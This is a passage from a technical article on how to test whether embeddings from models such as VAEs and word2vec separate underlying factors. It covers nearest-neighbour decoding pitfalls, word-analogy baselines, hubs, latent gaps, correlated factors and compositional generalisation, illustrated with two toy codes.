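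| B | all except (2, 2) | 1.5 | (3, 2) or (2, 3), tied |

The search gives the right answer for both codes when all sixteen objects are included and the step is long enough. Removing some of the objects can reverse the answer.

In Code A, a size step of 1.1 gives the vector (2.1, 1). The best match would be (2, 1), but the restricted gallery has no object whose size value exceeds its brightness value. The base is at a squared distance of 1.1² = 1.21, and (2, 2) is at 0.1² + 1² = 1.01, so the search returns (2, 2). Both factors have changed, so a perfectly disentangled code looks entangled. No other step would help, because the gallery has no larger object with a brightness of 1. Steps of less than 1 return the base, and longer ones return (2, 2) and eventually (3, 3). Gaps like this are common when factors are correlated.

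The opposite error can occur in Code B. The base has the embedding (1.41, 0), and a step of 0.8 moves it to (2.21, 0). The closest of the sixteen objects is (2, 2), which correctly shows size and brightness rising together. If (2, 2) is missing, the objects (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie at a squared distance of about 0.51, closer than the base at 0.64. The software will probably return whichever comes first in its list. Both differ from the base in only one factor, so the entangled code looks disentangled.

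Listing several neighbours instead of one catches this second error. If (2, 1) and (1, 2) are listed at the same distance, the step favours neither factor. Trying a longer step also catches the error, because at 1.5 both factors change.

A third check, which works for both errors, is to compare the returned example's embedding with the altered vector on the coordinates that were supposed to stay fixed. If the mismatch on those coordinates is large, the result is weak evidence about the coordinate under test. In the Code A example, the returned object has a brightness coordinate of 2 where the altered vector has 1, so the change in brightness came from the gallery. In the Code B example, the returned object is 0.71 away from the altered vector on the second coordinate. By contrast, a step of √2 in Code B with the full gallery lands exactly on (2, 2). The untouched coordinate matches, so the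 mixing must come from the code.

Ma and colleagues recognised that usually no item matches the altered vector, so they designed their search to reduce the mismatch. They first found the range of values for the tested coordinate over which the altered vector stayed closest to the same product category. They divided this range into sections with roughly equal numbers of items and took one item from each to form a row. The tested coordinate therefore rises steadily along the row, and the search can't keep returning the starting item. Among the possible rows, they looked for one whose items resembled the starting item, and one another, on all the other coordinates.

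This method is better than a plain search, but it can't return items that aren't in the gallery. In the restricted gallery for Code A, the only objects of size 2 are (2, 2) and (2, 3), so the method would still return (2, 2) and brightness would still rise.

The rows of bags were also selected examples. Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, later scored MacridVAE and four other models for disentanglement on four datasets of user behaviour. MacridVAE scored between 0.12 and 0.22, out of a perfect 1. It had the best score on only one dataset, and on the other three it scored below PureSVD, a simple matrix method with no training term for disentanglement.

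These scores are consistent with the rows of bags. Dervishaj and colleagues scored the embeddings of users, not items, and had to construct the factors from tags, categories and bookshelves because the collections don't list the true factors. A coordinate could control bag size and still score badly on those constructed factors. But the scores are a reason not to generalise from a few good rows to the whole embedding.

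### The word-analogy test

The best evidence about nearest-neighbour decoding comes from word embeddings, which researchers had used to solve analogies such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" The method adds the difference between the embeddings of "debugging" and "debug" to the embedding of "scream", then finds the nearest word. This changes many coordinates at once, but the decoding step is the same as in the one-coordinate test. An answer of "screaming" suggests that the embedding has a consistent direction for the "-ing" form, but does not prove it.

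In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) examined that conclusion with a standard set of analogies in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies, plurals and verb forms. He used three sets of embeddings from word2vec, a program that learns a word's embedding from the words near it. The sets of embeddings differed mainly in whether "near" meant within two, five or ten words.

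When every word in the vocabulary could be an answer, the word nearest the shifted vector was the starting word ("scream" in the example) in 93% of cases and the second word of the question ("debugging") in another 5%. In the remaining 2%, it was some other word.

Most studies had avoided this problem by excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers. With that rule, the method's average accuracy on the five-word embeddings was 0.60, ranging from 0.13 to 0.90 across categories. But when the starting word is excluded, the search returns the closest remaining word, which for "scream" may well be "screaming" even without any shift.

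To find out how much the shift contributed, Linzen compared the method with simpler ones:

- Returning the closest other word to the starting word, with no shift at all, was right for 70% of plurals.
- Moving in the opposite direction to the shift was still right for 45% of plurals.
- Adding the second word of the question to the starting word, without subtracting the first, did better than using no shift in ten of the 14 categories.

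The result for plurals mostly shows that a noun and its plural are close together. Still, the full method did better than the version with no shift in every category, averaging 0.60 against about 0.24. The shift's share of the score varies so much that the raw score is hard to interpret without the baseline. The two-word embeddings, for example, had the lowest overall score, 0.53, but the largest advantage over the baselines, so they gave the best evidence of consistent shifts.

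Linzen also reversed the questions. If the shift from city to state is consistent, so is the shift from state to city, because only the sign changes. Yet accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17 for US cities and from 0.90 to 0.53 for common capitals. The fall for US cities is plausibly because many cities share a state, so their shifts can't all be identical. But across the categories, the changes in accuracy correlated with the changes for the version with no shift (0.72), which again suggests that the score depends partly on which words are close together.

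The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) still lists these problems. It also describes a 2023 comparison in which newer language models seemed to solve some analogies by association with the third word, without using the first two.

### Why the starting word wins

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain these results by splitting the score into parts. Let b be the starting word, b* the correct answer and o the shift taken from the other pair. Let o* = b* − b be the shift that would have given the correct answer exactly. The test measures closeness by cosine, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Apart from a division by the vectors' lengths, the score of the correct answer is

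(b + o) · b* = b · b* + o · o* + o · b.

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The first term depends on how similar the starting word and the answer are. The second depends on whether the two shifts agree, which the test is supposed to measure. The third is the same for every candidate answer, so it can't affect which one is chosen.

Fournier and colleagues calculated the terms for 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each, using published word2vec embeddings. The first term was the largest. The agreement between shifts was positive in every relation but almost always smaller than the first term.

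The same algebra shows when the correct answer beats the starting word. If all word vectors have length 1, it does so only if

o · o* > 1 − b · b*.

For vectors of length 1, the right side equals ½‖b* − b‖². This is the switching rule again, with a general shift instead of a step along one coordinate. If the two shifts are equally long, the correct answer is the nearest neighbour only when the cosine between them is more than ½, so they must point within 60 degrees of each other.

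Fournier and colleagues found that the shifts differed too much in direction. Short shifts were not the problem, because the shifts were about equally long and about as long as the word vectors themselves. The table gives their word2vec results by type of relation. "Question words allowed" means that the search could return any word, including the words in the question.

| Type of relation | Accuracy, question words forbidden | Accuracy, question words allowed | Average cosine between shifts | Pairing consistency (chance = 0.5) |
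|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 0.686 | 0.099 | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Word formation, such as adding a suffix | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| Facts, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning, such as opposites | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.539 |

The average cosines are all well below ½. Allowing the question words as answers sharply lowers most of the scores, as expected. The score for facts rises slightly, probably because two pairs can share an answer, as when two countries share a language, and the usual rule of excluding the question words then excludes the correct answer.

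The last column contains their reply to the critics of word analogies. A cosine of 0.295 can be meaningful even though it may be too small for the search to return the right word. But a positive cosine doesn't prove much. If all the countries lie in one region and all the capitals in another, every shift from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the shift from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues found that deliberately mismatched categories could give a higher average cosine than the real ones, 0.260 against 0.198 for facts.

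They therefore compared the real pairs with shuffled ones, such as France with Beijing and China with Paris. Pairing consistency is the chance that the cosine between two randomly picked real shifts is higher than the cosine between two shuffled ones. It is 0.5 if correct pairing makes no difference.

The score of 0.851 is good evidence that these embeddings have regular directions for inflection, even though the honest version of the search finds the right word only 10% of the time. The evidence is much weaker for facts and word meaning. The choice of test also changes which embeddings look best. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge, scored only 0.360 on the usual inflection test but 0.924 on pairing consistency, the highest of the six sets of embeddings compared.

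So whether a search succeeds or fails is poor evidence of whether a direction exists. For a labelled gallery, a more direct check is to take pairs of examples that differ only in size and compare the differences between their embeddings. This needs no search and clearly distinguishes the two codes, since one step of size always changes the embedding by (1, 0) in Code A and by (0.71, 0.71) in Code B.

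### Neighbours that already differ in one factor

Excluding the base example in the one-coordinate test causes the same problem as with plurals. The nearest neighbours of the object (1, 1) are (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2), which are all at a distance of 1 and each differ from the base in only one factor. The nearest objects that differ in both factors are at a distance of 1.41. This holds for both Code A and Code B because they have the same distances.

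If the search can't return the base, a step of zero appears to change exactly one factor in either code. In Code B, every step shorter than 0.71 along the first coordinate returns (2, 1) or (1, 2), so the code wrongly looks disentangled.

Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, describe this property of grids, where the closest points lie along the axes and all others are at least √2 times as far away. They also trained 50 copies of a VAE on images that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. Even the best copy by a standard disentanglement score had learned a rotated version of the grid, like Code B.

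Searching first with the unaltered embedding, and excluding the base example from the results, gives a baseline. Only a difference from this baseline can be an effect of changing the coordinate. Changing the coordinate in the opposite direction is another useful control. If raising and lowering it both return the same brighter object, the change in brightness probably reflects which examples were near the base.

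### The choice of distance, and hubs

The result also depends on how the search measures closeness. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so it can miss a change that only makes the vector longer. In Code A, the objects with brightness 0 and sizes 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), which all point the same way. Adding 1 to the size coordinate of the first gives (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with all three. Euclidean (straight-line) distance picks the object of size 2, whose embedding matches exactly.

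The two measures agree when all the gallery embeddings have the same length. Otherwise, it makes sense to use the measure the model uses. Ma and colleagues, for example, compared items by cosine because their model used cosine to predict clicks.

The inner product, which many search systems use, behaves quite differently. *GleanVec* (2024) gives a formula that connects it with Euclidean distance. For a query q, the closest gallery vector y is the one with the largest value of

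q · y − ½‖y‖².

The inner product keeps only the first part, so it favours long vectors. In Code A, with the unaltered object (1, 1) as the query, the inner product is 2 for the object itself and 6 for (3, 3). The vector (3, 3) ranks first for every query with two positive coordinates, whichever coordinate the tester has changed.

An example returned for a large share of queries is called a hub. Ma and colleagues had a related problem when training a model to assign each item to one of seven categories, each with its own vector. With the inner product, most items ended up in a single category. They explain that one category vector can grow extremely long and attract nearly all the items. When they used cosine similarity instead, all seven categories received a substantial number of items.

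Euclidean distance can also produce hubs, for a different reason. In the earlier example with 100 independent coordinates, the squared distance between two random examples is about 200, but the squared distance from a typical example to the gallery average is only about 100. If the gallery contains an example at that average and the base is excluded from the search, that example is likely to be the nearest neighbour for almost any base and coordinate. Its factors would then appear in many results despite being unrelated to the perturbation.

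The tester can easily check for hubs by running the search for many base examples and coordinates and counting how often each gallery example comes back. If a few examples account for most of the results, the tester should repeat the test without them and see whether the conclusion holds.

### Sorting the gallery by one coordinate

In a simpler method, the tester sorts the gallery by one coordinate and looks at the examples at each end, without altering any vectors.

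Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) did this in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* to find shortcuts, which are accidental cues that let a classifier predict a label without using the relevant property. One of their datasets has 2,533 images labelled as good lemons, bad lemons or empty background. They trained a β-VAE with ten coordinates and, for each coordinate, displayed the 27 images with the lowest values and the 27 with the highest. For one coordinate, most of the images at one end were close-ups of bad lemons, and most at the other end were good lemons photographed from further away.

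The list alone doesn't show whether this coordinate encodes the quality of the fruit, the distance of the camera or both, because the two change together in the photographs. Müller and colleagues used a traversal to identify it as the zoom level. The correlation was itself the discovery for their purpose, since a classifier could use zoom level to predict quality, but it makes disentanglement harder to test.

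In the full gallery of sixteen objects, the top and bottom of Code A's size coordinate each contain four objects, one of each brightness, so the coordinate clearly doesn't encode brightness. If the gallery is restricted to objects at least as bright as they are large, the only object of size 3 has brightness 3, while the objects of size 0 have an average brightness of 1.5. The size coordinate therefore seems to encode brightness as well.

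Nearest-neighbour decoding is closely related to extreme-value lists, which sort examples by their value on one coordinate. As the step δ grows, the term 2δ(y − x)ᵢ outweighs ‖y − x‖², and whatever the base was, the search returns the top entry of the list for coordinate i. A short step keeps the result close to the base but may return the base itself. The method of Ma and colleagues lies between these two cases, because it takes items from different parts of the sorted list but prefers those that match the starting item on the other coordinates.

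The lists are still a good place to start. They take little effort to make, they can't contain an unrealistic picture, and they don't depend on a choice of step. The tester can use them to guess what a coordinate might encode, then look for pairs of examples that separate the possibilities, such as a good lemon in close-up and a bad one from a distance.

### Training a generator on a frozen encoder

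If the gallery lacks the combinations the test needs, the remaining option is to train a generator on the frozen encoder, as Maziarka and colleagues did. An ordinary generator produces only one picture per embedding. If the embedding doesn't specify the background, the generator fills in one background or a blur of several, and the tester can't tell which details came from the embedding.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, froze an image encoder and trained a diffusion model to produce images that match a given embedding of 2,048 numbers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, so different starting noise gives different pictures for the same embedding. The embedding likely contains the features these pictures share and not the ones that vary.

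This works only if the generated pictures match the embedding. Bordes and colleagues checked this by feeding the pictures back into the encoder and ranking the original image among 50,000 real images by closeness to the result. A rank of 1 means no other image was closer. The average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four encoders trained without labels, but 5.65 for an encoder trained to classify images. The pictures for that encoder are therefore less reliable evidence of what its embeddings contain.

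The label-free encoders learn by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image, such as crops and recoloured versions. During training, they have a small extra network on top, called the projector, which users normally discard afterwards. Pictures generated from the projector's output varied widely, while pictures generated from the layer below kept even the animal's pose and size. That layer also retained the background colours and whether the image was in colour or black and white, although training had pushed the model to ignore such differences. A single nearest neighbour could easily hide this contrast between the layers. A simple classifier was also more accurate when using the lower layer (69% to 75%) than the projector (61% to 65%).

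A feature can stay constant across the generated pictures even if the embedding doesn't record it. If nearly all the training photographs of cows showed grass, for example, the generator could draw grass behind every cow without any information about the background in the embedding. A good control is to change the background of the original image, encode it again and see whether the generated pictures show the new background. Bordes and colleagues ran this kind of control with several changes to the image. The generated pictures reflected changes in scale and colour, but not vertical shifts, which suggests that the embedding doesn't record vertical position.

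They also altered embeddings directly. Starting from a photograph of a dog wearing clothes, they found its nearest neighbours and identified the coordinates that were most often non-zero among them. Only one dog in this group wore clothes, so the shared coordinates presumably described the dog and its surroundings. When they set these coordinates to zero, the generator drew various clothes with no dog. When they replaced these coordinates with the values from a photograph of a dog without clothes, it drew that dog in clothes.

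The result suggests that the encoder stores the clothes at least partly apart from the dog. Because the test changes a whole group of coordinates at once, it doesn't show that any single coordinate carries one factor. The evidence is also limited to a handful of pictures, and Bordes and colleagues describe the procedure as a simple heuristic that works less well for encoders trained to classify.

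Generators can also make up for a limited gallery when the data is text. Petersen and colleagues describe a system from 2022 that solves analogies about word forms by applying the usual shift and spelling out the answer letter by letter, so it can produce words outside any fixed vocabulary. It was almost perfect in eight languages. But its encoder and generator were built for the task, so its success doesn't show that ordinary word embeddings contain equally regular shifts.

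Some image generators also depend on nearest neighbours. Bordes and colleagues contrast their diffusion model with IC-GAN, which learns to produce pictures resembling up to 50 of the nearest training images to a given embedding. If those neighbours are all brighter than the base, IC-GAN's pictures will tend to be brighter too. The diffusion model is better suited to this test because it tries to match the exact embedding. It will also generate an image for an embedding that no photograph could have produced, such as the one for clothes without a dog.

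## Altered embeddings that no real example produces

Changing an embedding and reading the result shows how a model represents real inputs only if a real input could have the altered embedding. Changing one coordinate while holding the rest fixed can produce a vector far from the embedding of any real example. A nearest-neighbour search then returns a poor match, but it also does so when the gallery lacks the right item. A generator still produces an image from such a vector, and the image may look normal.

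In Code A, the embeddings of the sixteen objects fill a four-by-four grid, so giving one object another's size coordinate always produces the embedding of some object. In Code B, u and v take seven values each, which makes 49 combinations, but only 16 of them belong to objects.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates between real embeddings always gives another real embedding only if every combination of the coordinates' values occurs. Any combination of values that occur separately can be built by starting from a real embedding with the first value and copying in each remaining value from a real embedding that has it. If every swap gives a real embedding, the finished combination is also real. A filled disc of radius r fails this condition. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its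 edge, but combining their non-zero coordinates gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre.

Code A can fail it too. If the only objects that exist are the ten whose size and brightness differ by at most 1, six of the sixteen grid points are unsupported. So a vector can be unsupported either because the coordinates mix factors or because some combinations of factors don't occur.

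Such vectors don't always give misleading results. If the difference between the altered vector and a real one doesn't affect the later layers, the output is the same for both. But Grant and colleagues also build a small network that gives misleading output. It assigns an input to class A if three hidden units add up to a positive score. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input makes the network label it A, as intended. For one of the two class B inputs, however, the whole score comes from a unit that is inactive for every real input of either class. A traversal that looks clean could be an artefact in the same way.

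### Gaps in embedding space

A VAE's generator trains only on vectors drawn from the encoder's bell curves for real inputs. The training penalty pulls those curves towards the target distribution, but they may leave parts of it nearly empty, and the generator gets almost no training on vectors from those parts.

In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) trained a β-VAE with 80 coordinates on restaurant reviews. One coordinate alone predicted whether a review was positive or negative with about 75% accuracy, while the others did no better than guessing. They moved this coordinate by one and two standard deviations, and to the most extreme value in the training data.

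One test review complained that a pizza came without toppings and lacked flavour. The smallest change to the coordinate left the review negative. The largest made it positive but also replaced the complaint about the pizza with praise for the service and for food that was "top notch in charlotte". The coordinate predicts the sentiment of real reviews, but a tester who saw only these sentences might wrongly conclude that it has little to do with sentiment. The tester might instead conclude that it mixes sentiment with everything else.

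To test whether gaps caused the change of subject, Xu and colleagues centred a bell curve on each training review's embedding and measured how likely the altered embeddings were under the combined distribution. Across 1,000 test reviews, longer steps produced less likely embeddings. They also built a model that keeps part of each embedding inside a region that training fills. Changes within this region barely affected the likelihood, and the model could make the pizza review positive and keep it about the pizza. This supports their explanation, but the new model also has a different encoder for that part of the embedding, so some of the original coordinate's side effects could still be ordinary entanglement.

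Xu and colleagues found that a text model's embeddings formed many separate clusters, while an image model's formed one connected region. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports that standard text VAEs have no gaps in their embeddings, and that gaps appear when people try to fix posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every input nearly the same bell curve and the generator ignores the embedding. The two findings are compatible, because Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.35 and extra encoder training, both of which counteract collapse. A text model without gaps may have embeddings that contain very little information.

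The embeddings of image models can have gaps as well. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) trained a VAE with 16 coordinates on handwritten digits. Four of the coordinates collapsed, and plots of several pairs of coordinates showed holes or separate clusters. Checking the range of each coordinate separately would not reveal these holes. For example, in the world of ten objects, sizes and brightnesses from 0 to 3 all occur, but no object has size 3 and brightness 0.

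Good reconstructions don't rule out the problem either, since they test the generator only on real embeddings. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that sort embeddings into a small number of discrete codes. The encoder's side and the generator's side may use different rules to assign codes, and how often the rules agree can change when the model generates from its target distribution instead of from real inputs.

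*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) confirms that gaps harm generated text. As a helpful control, it compares the output with that of an untrained generator. If a vector in a gap produces the same kind of incoherent text as the untrained generator, the trained generator is getting nothing useful from that vector. If the text is fluent but on the wrong subject, as in the pizza example, the generator can still produce ordinary sentences, but its output no longer reflects the input.

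### Moving only between real embeddings

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, calls these gaps dead zones and treats an unusual length as a warning sign. In a space of 100 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every random vector has a length close to 10. The midpoint of a straight line between two such vectors has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations below the mean length. White therefore moves between embeddings along an arc, which avoids the drop in length.

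Changing one coordinate of a real embedding has little effect on its length. For example, raising a coordinate from 0 to 3 increases the length of a vector from 10 to √109, or about 10.4. A traversal that holds the other 99 coordinates at 0 produces far less typical vectors, because their length never exceeds 3.

A vector of normal length can still lie in a region that contains no real embeddings. White's stricter remedy is to use only embeddings of real examples that the model did not train on. White encoded about 30,000 held-out photographs of faces, moved between nearest neighbours, and interpolated across the short distances between them. This keeps the pictures close to what the generator learned, but neighbours usually differ in many coordinates, so the method can't isolate the effect of one. White also considers real embeddings alone too restrictive for creative work, and allows interpolations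 and other combinations that stay near them.

A reasonable compromise for the one-coordinate test is to keep the perturbation but measure how far it moves the vector from real embeddings. One of the several ways Grant and colleagues describe to do this is to approximate the altered vector by a weighted combination of its nearest real neighbours and measure the remaining error. The tester can compute the same error for real embeddings left out of the neighbour set and exclude perturbations whose error is much larger. A low error reduces the risk of an artefact but doesn't remove it. Grant and colleagues say the same of their own method for keeping altered vectors close to real ones.

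### When large objects are nearly always bright

Suppose large objects are nearly always bright in the training data, and raising one coordinate makes a small dim object both larger and brighter. The encoder may have merged the two factors, or it may represent them separately while the generator, trained on almost no large dim objects, produces a bright one. The correlation can also come from the data the tester used to choose the perturbation.

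White ran into the last of these problems when computing a change that would add a smile to a face. The method subtracts the average embedding of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. Men made up 35% of the smiling faces in the photographs but 48% of the unsmiling ones, so the computed change included some of the difference between men and women. Subtracting it to remove a smile made faces look more male. White repeated some of the images to balance the groups and recomputed the change, and the side effect disappeared. The encoder and generator had stayed the same, so neither had caused the side effect.

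Träuble and colleagues studied the encoder's part by creating correlations of known strength. They drew pairs of factor values c₁ and c₂ with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A small σ keeps nearly all the images close to the line on which the factors rise together. They applied this to five pairs of factors from three image sets. For each pair and each σ, they trained six kinds of VAE with six settings and five random starts, or 180 models. This accounts for 2,880 of their 4,260 models, and the others tested a remedy.

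The table gives their average entanglement scores, which are higher when two factors are harder to separate. The number in brackets is the median for the pairs of factors they left uncorrelated.

| Linked factors | σ = 0.2 (strongest link) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing direction | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
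| Two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

In all three sets, the linked pair became more entangled as the correlation grew, but the effect was large only for size and viewing direction. The familiar example of two thoroughly merged coordinates comes from the set that links those two.

The merged factors were still recoverable. With 100 labelled images, a linear formula applied to the two mixed coordinates lowered the score for size and direction from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels only lowered it to 0.15. The linear method worked less well for factors with no natural order, such as colour. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without saying which, often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even though the factors were still correlated in the pairs. So correlated data doesn't force a model to merge factors if the training includes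 other evidence that they can change separately.

Later work has partly changed the goal. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that the parts of an embedding can't be statistically independent if they encode correlated factors, even with full labels. It proposes requiring independence only among inputs that share a factor's value, a condition close to Almudévar and Ortega's definition. Almudévar and Ortega also found some standard scores unreliable for correlated factors. Several, including modularity, fell short of their maximum on perfectly separated codes that they built by hand with strongly dependent factors. Matthes and colleagues prove that their criteria, which concern how each factor acts on the observation, can identify the factors even when the factors are statistically dependent.

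*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) introduces a training method that rewards a model when mixtures of parts from different embeddings decode to valid images, and does not penalise correlation between the parts. With one, two or three correlated pairs of factors, the method's average score on DCI, a common disentanglement measure, was 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.84 without correlation. The drop is smaller than the variation between runs. This is encouraging, but the score covers all the factors together, and Träuble and colleagues found that such overall scores can miss entanglement in a single correlated pair.

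### Combinations held out of training

Träuble and colleagues also tested combinations that their training data had practically ruled out. Their best-scoring model trained on strongly linked size and direction had coordinates that mixed the two, yet it could reconstruct images of large objects at small viewing angles. The embeddings of these images also continued the pattern of the training embeddings, as if completing a tilted grid. An entangled model can therefore handle at least some new combinations.

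Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, found the opposite pattern, in which models had well-separated coordinates but failed on new combinations of factor values. Their models received two images and an instruction naming one factor, and had to draw the first image with that factor taken from the second. This task encourages disentanglement, and the models they examined typically scored above 0.95 out of 1 for it. The training data included every value of each factor but left out a whole range of combinations.

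| Image set | Combination left out of training | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | squares in the right half | right place, wrong shape, such as an ellipse |
| Coloured solids in a room | pills in half of the colours | right colour, wrong shape, such as a sphere |
| Objects on a robot arm | cylinders in high positions | right height, wrong shape, such as a pyramid |
| Coloured solids in a room | warm floor with cold wall | correct |
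| Objects on a robot arm | cylinders or spheres with a salmon background | correct |

The encoder failed as well as the generator. When Montero and colleagues encoded images of the missing combinations, the embeddings were in the wrong places, often on top of those for combinations the model had seen. In a separate experiment, they removed the generator and trained the encoder to output the factor values directly, and it made similar errors. In another, they trained a full model on every combination, froze its generator, and trained a new encoder with some combinations missing. The frozen generator could draw every combination, so the remaining errors had to come from the encoder.

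Montero and colleagues explain the pattern by how the factors affect the image. Floor colour and wall colour determine separate pixels, so a model can learn each without the other, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. This fits their results, but overlap is probably not the full explanation, because size and viewing direction both affect an object's pixels and the model of Träuble and colleagues coped with them. Shape also has no natural order along which to extrapolate, but a model with discrete coordinates, designed for such factors, failed as well.

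Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, used no encoder. They trained a generator to draw a soft blob from its horizontal and vertical positions, given as separate inputs. The blob's positions in the training images formed a square frame with an empty middle, so the generator saw every horizontal and every vertical position but not every combination. For positions well inside the gap, it drew several blobs, roughly superimposing training images with the right horizontal position and others with the right vertical position. Measurements inside the network showed that the deeper layers gradually mixed the two positions again.

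Training the generator to draw each factor separately helped. Liang and colleagues added images of single vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing one position. A generator trained only on stripes drew crossed stripes in the gap, and adding a few blobs from outside the gap to the training images was enough to make it draw blobs there instead. With stripes included, the number of images needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to the image's width, rather than roughly with the cube of the width, as it did when training used only blobs. A different design, with a penalty that favours simple patterns for each position, also worked. These results are for small networks and one very simple task, and Liang and colleagues don't claim that the remedies work everywhere.

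A bad picture is weak evidence against an embedding. Burgess and colleagues saw double blobs in a VAE whose coordinates mixed horizontal and vertical position, but Liang and colleagues also saw them with perfectly separated inputs. A tester who gets two blobs from a vector that no real example produces therefore can't tell whether the coordinates are mixed. Encoding a real example of the missing combination may not settle the matter, because the results of Montero and colleagues show that the encoder may misplace that example too. Their results also weaken the inference from the letter experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, since a model that fails to draw a B in fifth position may still have separated letter and position for the strings it had seen.

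Re-encoding the decoded picture can help to locate an error, but this check uses the same encoder and is subject to the same failure.

### The case for testing on unseen combinations

Some researchers would reply that a disentangled model should handle new combinations of factors. Träuble and colleagues argue that a good model should be able to represent a change in foot length without a change in height, even if the two always rise together in its data. A model that can't do so may fail when the correlation changes, for example in people of a different age. Montero and colleagues go further and suggest that their models merely associated images with factor values, without learning how the factors combine to produce an image. On this view, a failure counts against the model even when no real example produces the altered vector, because disentanglement was supposed to prevent such failures.

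*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) makes the disagreement precise by defining two properties. A model disentangles the seen combinations if each part of its embedding matches one concept (a factor or group of factors) throughout the data. It generalises compositionally if the same match also holds for every recombination of the values in the data. In the world of ten objects, the first property covers only those ten, while the second covers all sixteen. An encoder could follow Code A exactly on the ten and give the other six arbitrary embeddings.

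No amount of data about the ten objects can determine the other six unless something restricts how factors combine. The simplest restriction is that each factor adds its own contribution to each pixel. The missing combination then follows from three known ones:

large dim = large bright + small dim − small bright.

In this example, a disc on a black background has pixel value 1 if it is dim and 2 if it is bright. At the centre, the formula gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which is correct. A pixel that only the large disc covers is 0 for both small discs, so the formula gives 2 + 0 − 0 = 2, although the correct value is 1. A generator using this formula would draw a dim disc with a bright ring around it. The formula fails because size and brightness interact at the pixels in the ring, as shape and position do in the images of Montero and colleagues.

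Brady and colleagues prove that both properties can be achieved under somewhat richer forms of interaction, provided that different concepts interact more simply than the parts of a single concept do. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) gives a result for the additive case, for scenes made of several objects. The result requires both a generator with a suitable structure and an encoder trained to invert that generator on new combinations. This fits the experiments, in which either part could fail without the other failing.

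Recent models do better, though not yet on the exact task that the earlier ones failed. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) introduce a network layer that stores each factor's value with a label for the factor. It had lower error than two standard layers on unseen combinations of interacting factors. But they supplied the factor vectors by hand, so the experiment didn't test encoding images. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tested image encoders by asking questions about scenes with new combinations of properties. Encoders that give each object its own vector did better on the harder tests. Ordinary encoders could catch up on the easier ones, usually with more varied data and a larger model to answer the questions.

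The narrower test uses combinations that occur in the data and checks whether the encoder separates the factors of real inputs. This matters to anyone who wants to read a property from an embedding, or remove it, in data like the training data. Encoding real pairs that differ in one factor can check this without any altered vectors. The broader test checks whether the model can recognise and produce objects unlike any in its training data, which matters to someone who wants a slider that makes large objects dim. It requires real examples of the missing combinations, kept out of training, so that the tester can see where the encoder places them and compare the generator's pictures with the real ones.

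## Coordinates and directions

Suppose that decoding causes no trouble. Every altered embedding belongs to a real object, the decoder is accurate, and changing any one coordinate still changes both size and brightness. It is then tempting to conclude that the model has not separated the two factors. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Changing any single coordinate changes both size and brightness.
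2. Therefore no coordinate carries only one of the two factors.
3. If the model had separated the factors, each would have its own coordinate.
4. Therefore the model has not separated them.

Step 3 is the weak step. It holds by definition if "separated" means "disentangled", but then the argument shows only that the embedding is entangled. People usually want to know whether the model distinguishes size from brightness, and it can do that without a dedicated coordinate for either.

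In Code B, for example, adding 0.71 to both coordinates makes the object one level larger without changing its brightness. Adding 0.71 to u and subtracting 0.71 from v makes it one level brighter without changing its size. Size and brightness each have their own direction, and the two directions are at right angles, but neither runs along an axis.

Code B is a rotated and flipped copy of Code A, so all distances are the same in both. One code passes the test and the other fails only because adding 1 to the first coordinate changes the object differently in each.

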